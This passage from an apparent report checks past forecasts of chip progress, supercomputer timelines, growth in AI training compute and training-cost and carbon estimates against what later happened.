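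The final edition reversed course. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) reported simulations in which electrons tunnel through a switched-off transistor once its gate is shorter than 10 nm, and concluded that gates in existing designs could not be shortened further after 2020. *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016) reported that manufacturers would have to stack transistors in layers to fit in more of them. That forecast was too pessimistic about density, since TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes both packed transistors more tightly without stacking them. The 2015 roadmap was also too optimistic about the next design, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. HPCwire reported that it was expected around 2019, but Samsung began production in 2022 and TSMC in late 2025.

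Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, is the clearest case of engineers underestimating how quickly a new approach would advance. In 2011 they expected manufacturers to start stacking memory cells in 2016, with 8 layers, and to reach 128 layers in 2026. The first stacked product came out in 2013 with 24 layers, and Micron was shipping chips with 232 layers by 2022.

### Dark silicon and Huang's law

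If every new generation runs hotter, a chip with a fixed power budget can't use all its transistors at once. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues combined the ITRS's transistor projections with data on real processors and a model of how parallel programs use many cores, holding chip area and power constant. They projected that 21% of a chip would have to stay off at the 22 nm generation and more than half at 8 nm. The average speed-up on parallel programs by 2024 would be 7.9-fold, about 16% a year, compared with 32-fold if speed doubled with each of the five generations.

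This was a good forecast for ordinary processor cores. AI Impacts found that processor benchmark scores per dollar also grew by 16% a year from 2006 to 2020, although that is a gain per dollar, not per chip. The two Nvidia chips compared in the previous section, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025, allow a rough check at constant power. The GB300's ordinary FP32 cores are 8.6 times as fast as the P100's, but the chip draws at least 4.4 times the P100's 250 watts. Speed per watt therefore at most doubled over nine years, while growth of 16% a year would have nearly quadrupled it. These are peak speeds rather than measured run times, but they don't suggest that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues were too pessimistic.

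At FP16, with tensor cores, the same pair of chips improved about 130-fold in speed, or up to 30-fold per watt. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had modelled many kinds of chip, including ones with GPU-style cores, but all ran general-purpose instructions. Fetching and decoding an instruction and moving its data can use far more energy than the arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how each of the first tensor cores multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one step, performing 64 multiply-add pairs per clock cycle. The power limit applied to these chips too, but they did far more arithmetic per watt.

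Nvidia's forecast, by contrast, overestimated progress. In 2018 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's graphics chips had become 25 times faster in five years, compared with the tenfold gain expected under Moore's law. This trend, which journalists named Huang's law, implies a doubling every 1.1 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a doubling every 1.43 years at FP16 and every 1.67 years at FP32, or 11-fold and 8-fold gains in five years. They find that Huang's law gives nearly twice the true rate of progress, because it covers only a few recent chips and mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4.

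Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a breakdown in 2023 that supports them. He attributed a 1,000-fold gain over ten years to four sources:

16 (shorter numbers) × 12.5 (specialized instructions) × 2.5 (better manufacturing) × 2 (skipping zeros) = 1,000

Manufacturing, the subject of the ITRS, contributed only the 2.5. The largest factor came from shorter numbers, which have little room left to shrink.

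### The exaflop machine

Supercomputer builders had a clearer target, a machine that reaches 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (one exaflop/s). The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year by their speed on Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations in FP64. Because the benchmark requires FP64, builders can't reach the target by using lower-precision numbers.

A machine first passed one teraflop/s (10¹² FLOP/s) on the TOP500 list of June 1997, and another first passed one petaflop/s (10¹⁵) in June 2008. A further thousandfold increase over the next eleven years would bring one exaflop/s (10¹⁸) in 2019, which was the widely expected date in 2011, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*. Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an editor of the TOP500, had bet Thomas Lippert of Germany's Jülich supercomputing centre $1,000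 that no machine would reach one exaflop/s by then. They doubled the stakes in June 2011.

Simon won easily. In November 2019 the fastest machine reached 0.149 exaflop/s, about a seventh of the target. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed the target in May 2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s, three years later than the straight-line projection. Two Chinese machines reportedly passed it in 2021, but China did not submit them to the list.

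Engineers who had studied the power supply did better. A 2008 study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked whether silicon could reach an exaflop by 2015 within 20 megawatts and 500 racks, according to slides by its leader, Kogge (2009). It concluded that current trends were "insufficient" for an exaflop machine within five to ten years, as Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* reported. The study was therefore a warning, though people sometimes remember it as promising a machine by 2015. insideHPC's *The Exascale Timeframe* (2012) reported that by September 2012 technology companies had moved their goal from 2018 to 2020, and that most said 2022 was perhaps more realistic. In an interview four months later, Simon and Jack Dongarra, another TOP500 editor, named power as the main obstacle, and The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told* (2013) put the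 wait at eight years or more.

The estimates of power themselves varied by a factor of 100:

| Estimate | Megawatts for one exaflop/s |
|---|---|
| DARPA study, target for 2015 | 20 |
| DARPA study, design using 2015 technology | almost 70 |
| Kogge, later and more detailed analysis | over 400 |
| Simon, scaling up the machines of 2013 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 19 |

The second and third figures come from the white paper *Exascale Research* (2011), which criticized the DARPA design for leaving out practical features such as error correction in memory. We can check them against the most energy-efficient machine of November 2015, which would have needed about 140 megawatts if scaled up to an exaflop/s. That is twice the design's figure and about a third of Kogge's revised one. Frontier's funders kept the power budget fixed while the date slipped, and the machine met the 20-megawatt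 target seven years after the study's date.

Simon was right about the date but partly wrong about the reason. In TOP500's *No Exascale for You!*, an interview from May 2013, he argued that recent gains in efficiency were a one-time benefit of switching to GPUs and simpler cores, and said "we're maxed out". Yet Frontier, which also gets most of its speed from GPUs, performs about 24 times as many operations per watt as Titan, the fastest machine at the time of the interview. He also offered to bet that all ten of the fastest machines would use GPUs or similar accelerators by 2015, but only four did in November 2015. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that all of the top five used GPUs by June 2025, so the shift he predicted did happen, but more slowly.

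Manufacturing problems also delayed supercomputers. The US government had planned for Aurora, a machine with Intel chips at Argonne National Laboratory, to become the country's first exascale computer in 2021. Intel fell behind on its new manufacturing processes, and Aurora did not pass one exaflop/s until 2024. Frontier used chips that AMD designed and TSMC made, so it did not depend on Intel's factories.

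### Parts and whole machines

By simple ratios, engineers predicted transistors better than supercomputers. The 2013 transistor targets for 2023 missed by factors of 1.1 (half-pitch), 1.4 (clock speed) and 2 (gate length), while the straight-line projection to an exaflop missed by a factor of 7 in 2019. This seems natural, because a supercomputer has more components and depends on budget decisions.

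But transistor dimensions change slowly, so even a poor forecast of them will have a small error. The forecasts rank differently when their errors are measured against the change that engineers expected. The ITRS projected that clock speed would rise by 48% between 2013 and 2023, but it rose by about 9%. A straight-line extrapolation of the TOP500 trend predicted that supercomputer performance would grow by three orders of magnitude between 2008 and 2019, but it grew by about 2.2 orders of magnitude. Only the half-pitch target did well on both measures.

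Engineers who extended one line of improvement, such as shorter gates or faster clocks, were usually too optimistic because they ran into a physical limit they already knew about. Those who calculated what a fixed design could achieve were too pessimistic about computing as a whole, because designers responded to the limit by changing the design. They stacked memory cells, replaced general-purpose cores with tensor cores, and moved supercomputers to GPUs. The ITRS had no row for such changes in processors, and an AI forecaster who relied on its transistor targets in 2013 would have missed most of the gain in AI chips over the next decade.

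## Forecasts from the growth of training compute

Faster chips explain only a small part of the growth in AI training compute. Nvidia's best datacenter chips became about 130 times as fast at FP16 in the nine years after 2016. The compute used in the largest training run grew about 300,000-fold in five years, between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, in October 2017. That estimate comes from *AI and compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018. It attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

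### How OpenAI measured the trend

OpenAI estimated training compute by counting operations wherever a paper described the network in enough detail, and from GPU time for a sizeable minority of systems. The two methods agreed closely for AlexNet.

Estimates for other systems were less certain. For Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, OpenAI estimated 22 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 31 from GPU time. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) For Google's translation system, OpenAI had to guess. It knew the GPU time for one version, but the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times. The production version therefore needed 10 to 100 times as much computation, and OpenAI used the geometric mean, about 32 times.

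Errors of this size hardly affect the growth rate, because the trend covers more than five orders of magnitude. If OpenAI had overestimated AlphaGo Zero's training compute threefold, the growth since AlexNet would be 100,000-fold, and the doubling time would rise by only a tenth. AI Impacts, which kept a copy of the original text, reports that OpenAI fitted a line with a doubling time of 3.43 months. The post first rounded this to 3.5 months, and OpenAI later used 3.4.

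### What people concluded in 2018

OpenAI wrote that with enough economic incentive, the trend could continue for "several more years". The hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits seemed far away.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was bolder. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", and added that this required no hardware breakthroughs. Unlike the written outlook, his forecast could be proved wrong.

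Carey quoted Brockman's statement in July 2018 and thought it too optimistic. Experiments were growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, on AI Impacts' figures. Developers would have to pay for nearly all of the growth, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey inverted one of the rates in this step. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which changes little.) He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He then asked how much anyone could pay:

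- Amazon and Google each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development. An experiment on the trend would reach that cost in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government spent about 1% of annual output on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The same share in 2018 was $200 billion, which the trend would reach in five to six years.
- Hardware 1,000 times cheaper than expected would add three to four years.

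Carey therefore gave the trend at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that these were upper bounds.

*Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, by Garfinkel, argued that OpenAI's numbers were a reason to expect slower progress, although many readers had taken them as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Observers already knew how much AI had improved, so if developers had used far more computation than anyone realized, each unit of computation must have produced less progress than observers had believed. They must also have overestimated how long the growth could last. Garfinkel concluded that progress would probably slow down soon, at a point that would disappoint people. He noted that in other fields, such as drug discovery, people usually treat rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign.

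Garfinkel allowed for one exception, which was that faster growth would bring human-level AI sooner if a known amount of computation were nearly sufficient for it. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, relied on this exception. It also pointed out that Garfinkel's argument assumes we can measure AI's abilities well. If we can't, learning about the extra computation could mean that the systems were more capable than they had seemed. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on a measure of ability that nobody had in 2018.

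### How fast the largest runs grew afterwards

The largest training run grew little over the next two and a half years. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in May 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. He estimated that the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 was more than two years.

To resolve the disagreement, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, including many more from recent years than the 15 behind OpenAI's trend. They found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. For OpenAI's own period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, based on 31 systems. OpenAI had therefore measured its period well, and the disagreement came from slower growth afterward.

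Sevilla and colleagues described the change in two ways. In one, a single trend slowed after 2017. In the other, which they preferred, a few large companies began a separate series of very large models in late 2015. Training compute for this series grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months, while ordinary models continued at the old pace. They said they were not confident in the distinction, because they had picked out the large models by eye and then chosen a numerical threshold to match.

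In 2024, when it had three times as many estimates, Epoch AI looked only at frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest when released. It found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year, though the date is uncertain by more than a year in either direction. Training compute for language models grew much faster, at 9.5 times a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth for the largest of them slowed to about 5 times a year after mid-2020. By then they had caught up with the largest systems of other kinds.

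The most recent figure is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, which puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020.

| Measured by | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 systems | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5-fold |
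| Sevilla and colleagues | 91 systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | frontier models without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

These later figures are less certain than OpenAI's in one respect. In 2018 OpenAI could confirm most of its estimates with the researchers who had trained the systems. Many companies now publish too little for a direct estimate, so Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

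### Carrying the line forward

AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest run known in mid-2025 was Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released that July. Epoch AI estimates it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two releases are 93 months apart, so a doubling every 3.4 months gives:

- doublings: 93 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 27.4
- growth: 2^27.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸
- extrapolated run: 1.6 × 10²³ × 1.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.7 × 10³¹ FLOP

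The actual training run used about 55,000 times less compute than forecast, an error of 4.7 orders of magnitude. Training compute grew about 3,100-fold over the period, or 2.8-fold a year.

Developers have since used a little more compute. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, the New York Times estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train, fifty million times as many as GPT-1 in 2018. That is about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The next table compares both runs with the 3.4-month line and with two growth rates that Epoch AI calculated from data up to June 2020, 6.9 times a year for frontier models and 3.2 times a year for notable models of all sizes. All three extrapolations start from AlphaGo Zero.

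| Growth rate | For July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 | For October 2026 | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.7 × 10³¹ | 55,000 times too high | 5.9 × 10³² | 650,000 times too high |
| 6.9 times a year | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 1,000 times too high | 5.7 × 10³⁰ | 6,300 times too high |
| 3.2 times a year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 times too high | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 6 times too high |

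The slowest rate comes closest, partly by luck. It describes typical notable models rather than the largest ones, but it suited AlphaGo Zero, which used exceptionally large amounts of compute for its time. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 instead. From there, growth of 3.2 and 6.9 times per year gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4 used four times the lower figure and one-thirteenth of the higher one.

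Doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero, training compute would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2023, the date of Brockman's forecast. The largest known model by then was OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. His forecast was too high by nearly four orders of magnitude after less than six years. The same trend would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2021. Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) have been estimating the chance that anyone will pass that level before June 2027.

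Epoch AI's forecast has done much better so far. In 2024 Epoch recommended growth of 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline for the future. The largest model in its data at that point was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Growth from there at the recommended rates gives 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. For October 2026 the same rates give 2.5 to 4.8 × 10²⁷, which is three to five times more than GPT-6 Astra used. GPT-6 Astra may not be the largest training run in the world, so this isn't yet good evidence of a new slowdown.

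The size of one final training run has become a poorer guide to what a company spends on computation. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while projecting that OpenAI's total spending on research computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that AI companies were using large amounts of computation for experiments to find out which training methods worked before committing to a long run. Epoch AI correctly expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

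### Why the line stopped

The small sample explains less of the error than one might expect. Even with the 3.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues estimated from 31 systems, the forecast for July 2025 is more than 10,000 times too high. More data would mainly have shown how uncertain the forecast was. The 95% interval around the 3.7-month estimate is 2.8 to 6.2 months. Extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025, it gives a range of 5 × 10²⁷ to 1.6 × 10³³ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude, and the actual figure is below that range. Extrapolating the whole interval in 2018, instead of only the best estimate, would have shown that an eight-year forecast was close to worthless.

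AlphaGo Zero and a slightly earlier version, AlphaGo Master, distorted the trend more. Unlike most AI systems, they used most of their training compute to simulate games that produced data. AlphaGo Master also used 22 times as much training compute as any earlier system in Sevilla and colleagues' data. Because both systems came out near the end of the period OpenAI studied, they made its trend line steeper and gave anyone who extended it an unusually high starting point. Epoch AI found that these two systems alone make growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Including them lowers the estimated growth after the slowdown from 4.2 times a year to 3.3.

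About half of the extrapolation's error comes from the pause in growth after AlphaGo Zero. During the first 31 of the 93 months, up to GPT-3, the largest run stayed close to AlphaGo Zero's level while the line with a 3.4-month doubling time rose more than 500-fold. That period accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.7 orders of magnitude of error, and the remaining 62 months account for 2.3.

Even without those two systems, growth was faster before 2018 than it has been since. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers at first used far less computation than was available, and then caught up. OpenAI's history of the period fits this. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, because few people had the software to train on more. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, and methods for spreading the work across more GPUs came later. A researcher can go from 2 GPUs to 200 within a few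 years using equipment that already exists. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, Epoch AI suggests, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to obtain. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, its first run at that scale, according to an interview with Brockman quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

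The GPT series went through a similar catch-up a few years later. GPT-1, released in June 2018, used about 9,000 times less training compute than AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 matched AlphaGo Zero within two years. From GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, the series' training compute has doubled slightly faster than every four months, nearly OpenAI's original rate. Since GPT-3, it has doubled only about every six and a half months. A forecaster who fitted a line to the whole series today would repeat the 2018 mistake of treating catch-up growth as a long-run trend.

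Cost limited the growth of training compute, as Carey predicted. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At the same price per operation, a training run in July 2025 that kept to the 3.4-month doubling trend would have cost about $27 trillion, more than the output of the US economy in the year Carey wrote.

But developers never came close to the ceilings Carey calculated. Grok 4 cost about a fortieth of his $20 billion limit for a private company, three years after the trend should have reached it. The trend ended almost as soon as he published, when the largest experiments cost around $10 million. Companies could have paid far more, so the limit in 2018 must have been what they were willing to spend on methods with unproven returns, or how quickly they could build clusters. Carey had said that the trend might stop early if AI research proved less economically useful than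 expected. His estimate therefore holds up as the upper bound he intended, though it was several years too late as a prediction of when the trend would stop.

He also calculated when experiments would pass certain milestones if the trend continued. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which he put at about 7 million petaflop/s-days (6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) using a middle estimate of the brain's needs. He expected the trend to reach it within 3.5 years, around the start of 2022. Grok 4 fell just short of that amount, and GPT-6 Astra passed it more than four years late. *On AI and Compute* used a much lower estimate of the brain's computation, which put the milestone near 10²⁵ FLOP. It predicted a run of that size within five years even if growth slowed, and GPT-4 reached it after four years.

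### Whether more compute meant less progress

Garfinkel was right that the growth could not last. His argument about past returns was also sound, since the same progress from more computation does mean less progress per unit. His forecast went wrong, however. The growth of the largest runs slowed around 2018, as he expected, but AI progress did not slow down with it in any lasting way. Epoch AI's index of model abilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

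The index doesn't go back to 2018, so it can't show how progress changed when compute growth first slowed. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the disappointment that Garfinkel predicted. One reason for the mismatch is that compute kept growing by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, far faster than Moore's law. Developers' leading language models used about 10,000 times more computation in 2026 than in 2020.

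The other reason is that progress never depended on computation alone. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to larger scale, which supports Garfinkel's premise that computation was a main driver. The remaining third came from other sources, including better algorithms, and a forecast based only on training compute cannot account for it.

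## Estimates of what training costs

The cost of training a model depends on whether the developer rents or owns the chips, and on whether the figure covers one training run or years of experiments, so several figures can be correct for the same model. Many estimates published in 2019 and 2020 were wrong or misread because they were based on different kinds of cost or on hardware that nobody had used.

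### Several prices for one model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated costs in several ways for models including OpenAI's GPT-4.

- **Cloud rental** multiplies the hours that the chips ran by a cloud company's hourly price.
- **Amortized cost** charges a run only for the value that the hardware lost while the run used it, plus electricity.
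- **Purchase cost** is the price of the whole cluster of chips, servers and network equipment.
- **Development cost** adds the experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, and the pay of the research staff.

| What the estimate covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud prices | about $80 million |
| All computing during development, amortized | $90 million |
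| All computing during development, plus staff | about $140–190 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The second row uses their finding that estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average. The fourth row is $90 million divided by hardware's share of development cost, which ranged from 47% to 64% across four models.

The gap between the first and last rows comes from the way amortization works. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which better ones appear, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth 72% of its price after one year. In their formula, a year of use costs about 32% of what the hardware was worth when the run began. A three-month run on a new $800 million cluster would therefore cost:

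$800 million × 0.32 × 0.25 = $64 million

The same run would cost about $34 million on two-year-old chips. The amortized figure is the better guide to a model's economics, and the purchase price shows who can afford to compete. None of the figures includes the cost of the datacenter building or of acquiring training data.

### GPT-3 and the $4.6 million figure

OpenAI never published the price of GPT-3. The best-known estimate comes from Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, written in June 2020 for Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li took the training compute that OpenAI had reported and asked what it would cost on Nvidia's V100 chips at the lowest rental price he could find:

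3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 28 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 355 years on one chip
355 years × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.6 million

Li judged that 28 trillion FLOP/s was a reasonable speed to assume. This was the V100's theoretical FP16 speed without its tensor cores, which could in principle run four times as fast, but he expected real programs to get only part of that gain. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, later obtained the measured speed of 24.6 trillion from OpenAI. With that figure the estimate rises to $5.3 million, so Li's was about 12% too low. The error was small because ignoring the tensor cores nearly offset his assumption that the chips would run at full theoretical speed.

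Li's estimate was accurate for one run at a cloud company's cheapest long-term rate, but not for what GPT-3 cost OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development, including experiments, at $4 million, which is less than Li's figure for the final run alone. Patterson and colleagues calculated that the run used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost only about $150,000 at the average US price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

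Later writers repeated Li's estimate without its conditions. A table in *An Overview on Language Models* (2023) lists GPT-3's training cost as over $4.6 million and its training time as 34 days on 1,024 A100s, a newer Nvidia chip than the V100s OpenAI had used. Together, these figures imply a price of about $5.50 per chip-hour, which is unrelated to Li's calculation.

### One run and a whole project

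In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Li, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020) estimated the cost of a single training run separately from the cost of a whole project. They worked at AI21 Labs, which trains language models, and drew on the company's own data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), they estimated $80,000 for one run at list prices and $1.6 million for a project that tried two configurations ten times each. For Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, they guessed well above $1.3 million for one run and perhaps $10 million for the project.

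The ratio between project and run has varied enormously:

| Project | Whole project ÷ one run |
|---|---|
| A university language-analysis model, 2018 | about 2,000 |
| AI21's estimate for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters | 20 |
| AI21's estimate for T5 | about 8 |
| Cottier and colleagues' assumption for frontier models (computing only) | 1.2 to 4 |

The first row comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) analyzed the logs of one of their own projects. They launched 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, at a cloud cost of $103,000 to $350,000, while training the model once cost $52 to $175. The ratio of project cost to single-run cost falls as models grow, because runs that cost millions are too expensive to repeat. Developers save money by experimenting on small models first, as Sharir and colleagues pointed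 out.

The ratio does not keep falling, though. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reported that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Multiplying the cost of a final run by four would have badly underestimated OpenAI's research spending.

Sharir and colleagues also forecast that costs would keep rising, because larger models performed better and had commercial value. They listed five things that might restrain the growth, and thought the most important was a shift towards structured knowledge and symbolic methods, which AI21 favoured. They were right that costs would rise. Spending on the largest runs grew even though computing became cheaper and networks more efficient, which were two of the other restraints they listed.

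### The carbon estimate that was 88 times too high

Strubell and colleagues' best-known estimate, in the same paper, was of the emissions from a Google architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate networks and keeps the best. They estimated that the search, which produced a translation network called the Evolved Transformer, would emit 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes including fuel, and would cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million on cloud GPUs.

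Patterson and colleagues, who included the Google researchers behind the search, retraced the calculation. Google's paper reported 979 million training steps in total. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step was as expensive as a step of the full-size translation model, which ran on eight P100 GPUs. In fact the search used a smaller stand-in network, 2.3 times cheaper per step, and fed it an eighth as much text at each step:

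- assumed: 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours × 8 GPUs ≈ 2.2 million GPU-hours
- actual setting: 979 million steps × 0.00012 hours × 1 GPU ≈ 117,000 GPU-hours

This mistake alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The rest of the gap arose because Google ran the search on its own TPU chips, which did 3.3 times as much of this work per unit of energy, in a datacenter that used less energy than average for cooling and other overheads. The final figure was 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 88 times lower than the original estimate of 284 tonnes.

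Only the factor of 18.7 is an error. Strubell and colleagues asked what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average US datacenter, which is still a fair question. Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that the details were scattered across the Google paper, so the mistake was easy to make.

In the same table, Strubell and colleagues also estimated the cost of running the search on TPUs. Using the training time that Google had reported for the smaller network, they got $44,000 to $147,000. That was about right, and their text used this estimate, giving the cost as at least $150,000. But people repeated the GPU estimate, which was 20 times higher. Only the GPU estimate came with a carbon figure, because nobody outside Google knew how much power TPUs drew.

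The error then spread. News reports presented the cost of the search as the cost of training a single model, though Google needed to run the search only once for a whole family of problems. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, wrote that the Evolved Transformer had taken more than 2 million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. Their 2022 revision kept the sentence and added a footnote that defends including search costs but does not address the wrong number of GPU-hours.

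### What lower error rates would cost

Thompson and colleagues mainly argued that deep learning would soon become too expensive to improve. They started from theory, in which a typical error measure falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The number of parameters has to grow with the data, so it also quadruples. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it must rise at least 16-fold.

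In practice the rise was much steeper. From 1,058 papers they collected results on standard tests such as ImageNet, in which a program sorts photographs into categories. Judging by the hardware that researchers had used, the computation for ImageNet grew with roughly the 14th power of the improvement in error. The best error rate was then 11.5%, at a cost of about $1 million, and the first target was 5%:

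(11.5 ÷ 5)¹⁴ ≈ 100,000, so the cost is about $100 billion

The estimated cost depended heavily on the choice of curve. When Thompson and colleagues counted operations inside the networks, the exponent was 9, and the same calculation gives about $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law and put the cost at 10¹⁹ dollars. They did not expect anyone to pay such prices, and concluded that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

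Two years later, in the revised paper, Thompson and colleagues listed the best results to date, which makes a partial check possible. The last column interpolates on their 2020 power law:

| Test | Best error, 2020 | Best error, 2022 | Implied cost of the 2022 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classifying photographs) | 11.5% | 9.0% | about $30 million |
| MS COCO (locating objects in pictures) | 46.7% | 36.7% | tens of billions of dollars |
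| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text) | 6.5% | 5.4% | about $5 billion |

Nobody spent anything close to the last two sums. The most expensive publicly announced model that Cottier and colleagues found up to the end of 2023 was GPT-4, at about $80 million in cloud prices. The projections were therefore too high by a factor of at least 250 for MS COCO and 60 for CoNLL 2003, and probably by far more, since these were ordinary research systems. The ImageNet projection is plausible, because progress there was slow and by 2022 the best system was still well short of 5% error. The revised paper raised the exponent for network operations from 9 to 12.5, which means halving the error would take more than 5,000 times as much computation.

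The 2020 dollar figures assumed that year's hardware and no improvement in methods. But one of the paper's statistical checks suggested that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power. Six years at that rate would cut the cost 100-fold. If FP16 speed per dollar also rises 41% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for datacenter chips, the target priced at $100 billion would cost about $130 million in 2026, roughly a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4. Thompson and colleagues reasonably doubted that the algorithmic gain applied fully to the best systems, but assuming no gain at all was a much stronger claim.

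### What the largest runs have cost

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to the training costs of 41 models that were among the ten largest when released. They found that amortized cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on cloud prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The rate rose to about 3-fold when they left out models trained on Google's chips, which Google doesn't sell and whose cost they had to estimate. They projected that the costliest publicly announced training run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027.

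Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. This agrees with its other figures, since training compute has grown 5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance every year:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

Growth of 2.4-fold or 3.5-fold a year is slower than Carey's 2018 projection of a tenfold rise every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At those rates, a tenfold rise takes 2.6 or 1.8 years, respectively.

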